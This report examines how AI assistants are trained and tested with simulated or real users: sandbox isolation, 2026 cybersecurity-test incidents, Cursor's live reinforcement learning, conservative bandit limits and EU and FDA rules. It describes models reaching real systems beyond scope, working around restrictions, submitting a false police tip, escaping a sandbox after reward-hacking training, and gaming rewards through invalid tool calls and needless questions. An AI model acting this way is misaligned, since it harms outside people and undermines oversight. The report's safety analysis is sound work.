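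Simulated tools also allow tests that would otherwise be too dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained in 80 environments where cheating could earn reward. In later tests, where another language model simulated every tool, the trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several public models misbehaved less. The rewards came from tasks, not users, but a pre-release test that teaches an assistant reward hacking may also make it more likely to try to escape the sandbox.

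### Realism against isolation

Each connection to the outside world makes a test more like real use, but lets the assistant's mistakes affect real people and systems. If the network is blocked, the assistant can't harm anyone outside the sandbox, but its behaviour depends on how well the stand-ins imitate real services. Saved copies of web pages are safe but go out of date. Read-only access provides current information, but a request can still send private details to someone else's server, and on some sites opening a link triggers an action, such as confirming a booking.

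Full internet access can cause harm outside the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on in a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this was AISI's standard practice at the time. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

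Isolation can also make a test less realistic, and an assistant that notices it is in a test may behave differently. How much realism a developer has to give up depends on the task. An assistant that handles refunds mostly needs the shop's records, which the shop can copy. One that buys things for people on other companies' websites needs stand-ins for sites that its developer doesn't control and that change without notice.

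### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several tests of how AI agents handled cybersecurity and web tasks affected real systems. These incidents are evidence about how far a developer can rely on a sandbox, but they don't show what agents learn from users' ratings, because the companies running the tests were not training the agents on user reactions.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they could reach outside systems without escaping the test environment.

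A correctly sealed sandbox can also fail. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's own review followed that disclosure.

The review depended on logs. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a batch, and the company didn't find the fourth incident until August, about seven months after the logs recorded it in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

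Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. One model stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Anthropic also blamed the set-up, because a model told that it has no internet access has reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real.

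Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The simulation was safe to run, but it didn't show what the newer models would do with real systems, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

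The false police tip came from a test on live websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. A saved copy of the page, with a form that didn't send anything, would have tested much the same ability.

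Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

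User feedback could reward an assistant for persisting, even if it does so through a workaround. A customer who gets a refund seldom asks how the assistant managed it, and would give it a thumbs up. If a sandbox leaks during training, a harmful action could therefore be reinforced as well as reach systems outside it. But the danger for ordinary assistants is probably smaller than the cybersecurity incidents suggest. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

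### Changes after the incidents

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By the end of August, it had

- added a live monitor that blocks an action before it runs if a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person
- moved high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation
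- asked outside testers to block internet access by default, check the configuration before every evaluation and monitor each run live
- asked them to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access

Outside testers should also confirm that a task can be solved, because models look for workarounds when it can't. In the refund sandbox, the mock payment service should sometimes fail, as real ones do, but the assistant needs a proper way to respond, such as telling the customer and passing the case to a person. Otherwise the assistant is likely to try workarounds, and a thumbs up from the customer will reinforce them.

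Anthropic made similar changes to its training. It paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and added a monitor to training too, modified so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. During a freeze that began in April, the company had already flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that models could earn by cheating.

More changes followed in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, and Fortune reports that the company was also changing its training to reduce such misbehaviour. AISI no longer turns on the internet by default in its cybersecurity tests. These decisions give up some realism for safety, since tests of web research now have to use saved or simulated pages.

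Several layers protect better than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the configuration is wrong in one test in 1,000 and a monitor misses one harmful action in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, a harmful action in a test has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past both. But Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that concerned the company most. Because of the model's reasoning, the monitor, like the model, treated everything as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

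Keeping real payment credentials and customers' addresses out of the refund assistant's sandbox is a simple extra safeguard. Without them, the assistant has no direct way to spend the shop's money or write to its customers, even if someone leaves the network open.

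## Learning from real users in small, limited steps

A sandbox can hold an exact copy of a programmer's files or a shop's records, but its users are still simulated. A developer who doubts the simulation can instead let the assistant learn from real users and limit how much damage each update can do before somebody notices. Cursor trains its coding assistant this way.

### A new version as often as every five hours

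Cursor calls its method real-time RL. The company first used it for Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. In March 2026, it described using the method for Composer, an assistant that edits files and runs commands. Jackson and colleagues describe five steps in each cycle.

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer, for example whether they keep an edit.
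2. The company gathers billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

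Replacing each version quickly keeps the data fresh. Ideally, Cursor trains each version only on users' reactions to that version. Training on reactions to an older version is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. But even fresh reactions are noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of them, which are hard to get from only a few users. Cursor limits how long each version is in use more than how many people use it.

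In an A/B test, Cursor measured how this training had changed Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest. If users had previously kept 80% of edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and some users may have complained less only because Composer answered faster. Still, both measures of user satisfaction improved, and because they are based on what people did with the work, they are harder to raise through flattery than thumbs-up ratings are.

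### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward.

A simplified reward shows why this paid. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it. If the chance of success is *p*, attempting the task earns

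*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average. A broken command earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 50%. On a task with a 30% chance of success, it avoids an expected loss of 0.4. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures. In the simplified version they would then earn −1, which is never better than trying.

The second hack was harder to fix. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't penalize them all. Monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, and Cursor changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues say the rate would otherwise have fallen steeply.

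The assistant in the CollabLLM experiment also learned to ask needless questions while training with simulated users who answered every one. Neither real nor simulated users reliably prevent this habit if the assistant is penalized too little for asking.

### The argument for real users

Jackson and colleagues train live mainly because people are harder to simulate than computers. Any model of the user adds error, which training on real sessions removes completely. The comparisons between simulated users and human participants support this point.

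Assistants may also behave differently in artificial environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and will try tricks there to get more reward. This is an interview remark, not a measurement, but it fits what other companies have found about evaluation awareness.

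Cursor's third claim is that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each hack works like a bug report. The two hacks only partly support this claim. Cursor caught the needless questions by watching the editing rate, and its scoring rule had ignored the broken commands altogether. Both problems came from how Cursor turned sessions into rewards. A rehearsal with the same scoring code could probably have exposed the broken commands before release, even with a crude simulated user, because that trick depends on how hard the task is, not on how people behave.

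Jackson and colleagues add, correctly, that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. The difficulty is ensuring that it does. For example, Meta's live users gave more hearts to a chatbot that cut their conversations short.

Cursor still uses simulation too. *Composer 2.5* reports training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind, an assistant removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. The synthetic tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking.

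### Where mistakes show quickly

Programming suits live learning unusually well. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Programmers can often see that code doesn't work, and most keep earlier versions of their files, so the harm from a bad edit is some lost time and irritation. They also want the code to work, so edits that please them mostly help them too.

A user may keep an edit with a security flaw for months because the program runs normally, and Cursor's measure would count that edit as a success. Cursor also expects Composer to work for hours in the background. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge a finished result, and a mistake could spread through much more work before anyone sees it.

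Advice about health or relationships lacks most of these advantages, because the harm can come late and be permanent. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, the harm from talking to a flattering assistant appeared over three weeks. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 100 versions in that time. Each would be replaced long before anyone could measure its effects on people's lives, and the reactions collected from users would have favoured the flattery.

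Balog and Zhai take the opposite view and argue for simulated users. Testing with people is slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly, while a developer can run the same simulated user against two versions of an assistant. The developer can also make that user a novice or an expert, and can generate conversations on subjects where real data is scarce or too sensitive to collect.

They also argue that a good assistant needs a model of its user anyway. In their chess example, people paired with an AI adapted to their level did better than people paired with a stronger, unadapted AI. An assistant that can predict what its user will understand is already simulating that user.

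Balog and Zhai concede much of Cursor's point about error. Language models tend to know more than ordinary people and to answer too perfectly, which they call the "superuser" effect. The models also lack the data to imitate how people lose patience, and may not reproduce the limits of human memory and attention. Balog and Zhai think a perfect user simulator would be about as hard to build as human-level AI.

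Their argument is strongest where live learning would do harm. With a simulated user, a developer can test what an assistant learns from someone who wants approval for a relapse, without training it on a real person in that situation. Cursor's argument is strongest for ordinary mistakes in everyday work, which do little harm to real users, while simulating those users introduces error. Early live learning with basic checks therefore seems reasonable for a coding assistant, but the developer of a companion or a source of medical advice should have much better evidence before the first live update.

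### Volunteers, small shares and stopping rules

Before any live test, a developer has to choose who takes part. In an opt-in trial, volunteers know that the version is experimental and can describe what bothers them, as some of ChatGPT's users did after the flattering update. But volunteers are probably more confident and more interested in AI than most users, and people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up. Their absence protects them during the trial, but it also means that the developer won't learn how the assistant treats people in a crisis.

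An A/B test with randomly chosen users is more representative. OpenAI runs its A/B tests after its safety checks and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which mainly measure what people like. Limiting the test to a small share of traffic protects most users, but it couldn't make up for this weakness in the GPT-4o test.

Each version should stay frozen while people use it and the developer trains its successor separately. The developer can then trace each complaint to a specific version and has time to remove suspicious ratings before training on them. How long to keep a version frozen depends on how slowly the feared harm develops. A few hours may be enough to reveal broken code but not dependence on an AI companion.

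Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If every update makes the assistant 0.1% less helpful, no single comparison will look alarming, but after 100 updates the assistant will be almost 10% less helpful. A developer can catch this by keeping one old version as a permanent reference and testing every new version against it too.

It is best to write down the conditions for stopping before the trial starts, when nobody yet has good results to defend. A check that wrongly flags 5% of harmless versions would interrupt training about once every four days at Cursor's top speed, and staff who see many false alarms will be tempted to ignore the next one. It therefore makes sense to wait for solid evidence before stopping over complaints or undone edits. For severe harm, such as encouraging someone to stop essential medication, one confirmed case should be enough to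 pause, because more people could be harmed during the wait for statistical certainty.

Stopping a trial also requires an earlier version to return to. Restoring that version across a large service can be slow, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A developer can make a rollback faster by keeping the old version running for most users throughout the trial, so that only the trial users have to be switched back.

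### A floor under the total reward

These limits don't determine how many people should get the new version or how quickly that number can grow. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical answer. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The paper's example is a company that wants to try new website designs without ever letting its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level.

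Let *μ*₀ be the average reward of the old system, and *μ*ₛ the average reward of whichever system the program chose in round *s*. The rule is that

*μ*₁′ + *μ*₂′ + … + *μ*ₜ′ ≥ (1 − *α*) × *μ*₀ × *t* for every round *t*,

where *μ*ₛ′ is that chosen system's average in round *s* and *α* is the share of reward the company is willing to lose. The words "for every round" matter. A plan to lose heavily at first and make up for it later would break the rule.

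Suppose users keep 80% of the old assistant's edits, so *μ*₀ = 0.8, and the developer accepts a loss of 10%. The average must then stay at or above 0.72 per reply. Each reply from the old assistant adds an average of 0.08 to the margin above this floor. Users might reject an edit from an untested version, which would reduce the margin by 0.72. It takes nine replies from the old assistant to offset one rejected edit, so the new version can write at most one reply in ten.

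As reactions come in, the developer no longer has to assume the worst. Wu and colleagues' method calculates a cautious lower limit for the new version's average reward, and uses it to revalue the experiments already made. If the limit is *L*, the new version's share of all replies so far can be at most

0.08 / (0.8 − *L*),

or everything once *L* reaches 0.72. The table assumes that users keep 85% of the new version's edits throughout. The limits come from the paper's simplest formula, with a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong.

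| Edits judged by users | Lower limit on new version's reward | Largest share of replies so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 100% |

The new version gets more traffic only as evidence for it accumulates. If users kept only 60% of its edits, the limit would never rise far enough to release it to everyone, and the old assistant would keep most of the traffic. Wu and colleagues also considered a simpler plan, in which the company uses the old system until it has built up enough reward to cover any later losses, then experiments freely. They prove that this plan multiplies the reward lost while learning, whereas their method adds only a limited amount to that loss.

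The calculation requires a reaction to nearly every reply. Kept and undone edits come close to providing that. With a signal as rare as hearts, a 10% loss would be far too small to detect in 10,000 replies. The method also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same, but users' tastes can change.

Another assumption is that the old system can always start rebuilding the budget. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this may not hold when one action affects what happens next. If an experimental version has messed up a programmer's files, the old assistant will do worse than usual on them. The paper therefore advises extra caution with any action that could lead to a state that is hard to recover from.

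### Harm that an average hides

A floor under the total reward lets good results offset bad ones. In the example, 1,000 replies from the old assistant build up a budget of 80, enough for 111 worthless replies in a row. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which the expected reward must stay above the floor in each round. Past success then can't offset a bad reply, but the developer has to know much more about a new version before trying it.

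Averages over people cause the same problem. Suppose a new version earns 0.84 from 98% of users and nothing from the other 2%. Its average is

0.98 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.82,

which is better than the old assistant's 0.8. The rule would approve it for everyone. In fact, with a floor of 0.72, it would allow about 14% of users to get nothing as long as the rest were at 0.84.

A developer can reduce this risk by setting a separate floor for each group, such as older users or people who write in dialect. Collecting enough reactions from small groups takes longer. To collect 10,000 reactions from a group that makes up 2% of users, a representative trial would have to collect about 500,000 in total. The developer also has to know which groups to look for.

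Separate floors don't help when the people an assistant harms give it good ratings, as the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' therapy chat did. The rule also assigns a value of zero to the worst possible reply, whether that is a useless line of code or advice that puts someone in hospital, so limiting lost reward to 10% doesn't limit harm to 10%.

### European rules on testing and continued learning

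The European Union's AI Act has rules on live testing and continued learning, mainly for AI it classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk categories. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant usually falls outside these categories, so the rules would not normally govern training like Cursor's.

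The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines. The table follows the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Real-world testing and consent (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date |
| Each country must have a regulatory sandbox running (Article 57) | 2 August 2027 |
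| Continued learning (Article 15), for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Continued learning (Article 15), for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. Article 15 still contains the rule on feedback loops. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against people who try to manipulate the training data, which would cover the kind of voting attack that Hillel and colleagues demonstrated.

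A regulatory sandbox under Article 57 is a period of supervised development, not a sealed computer system. The developer and a public authority agree on a plan for it, which can include tests on real people. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. A developer who follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to others.

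Developers can also test high-risk systems on real people outside such a sandbox, under Article 60. Its main conditions resemble the limits a careful developer would set anyway.

- The national authority must approve a testing plan. In most cases, 30 days without an answer count as approval.
- The test can last up to six months, with one extension of six more.
- Participants must give informed consent, and can leave at any time without giving a reason.
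- It must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides.
- After a serious incident, the developer must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test, and must have a way to recall the system promptly.

Law enforcement can sometimes proceed without consent, but only if the test has no negative effect on the people involved. Otherwise, Article 61 requires the developer to explain the test's purpose, its expected length and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. A company therefore couldn't run the usual A/B test, in which users don't know they are taking part. It would have to ask for volunteers first and choose among them at random.

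These rules don't fit learning from reactions perfectly. People who leave can have their personal data deleted, but Article 60 doesn't specifically address a model that has already learned from their ratings. The reversibility requirement works for a hiring score but not for a hurtful message that someone has already read. Article 60 also covers only tests before a system goes on the market. After that, a system that keeps learning comes under Article 15 and the Act's rules on monitoring. Changes that the developer planned in the original assessment don't count as a "substantial modification".

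### Changes agreed in advance

American medical regulators have a more detailed method for handling planned changes, called the predetermined change control plan. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application for changes that follow a plan the FDA has authorized. The agency's guidance covers changes that people make by hand and those that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". A plan must describe the changes and how the manufacturer will test them, assess their benefits and risks, and explain how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

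The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, but the law lets the agency require a plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify if the device stops working as intended.

A developer could write a similar plan for an assistant that learns from its users. The plan might allow updates to change the length and tone of replies but not the advice about medication. Each new version would have to answer the same 10,000 recorded messages as a fixed reference version, and the developer would withdraw the new version if flattery rose above a stated level. The hard part is describing the changes, because nobody can fully predict what an assistant will learn from what users reward. The developer can only specify which changes it will refuse to release, and it needs tests that detect them.

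Manufacturers have been slow to use these plans even for medical devices. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI-enabled devices did not have one between 2023 and 2025. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the research, called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.
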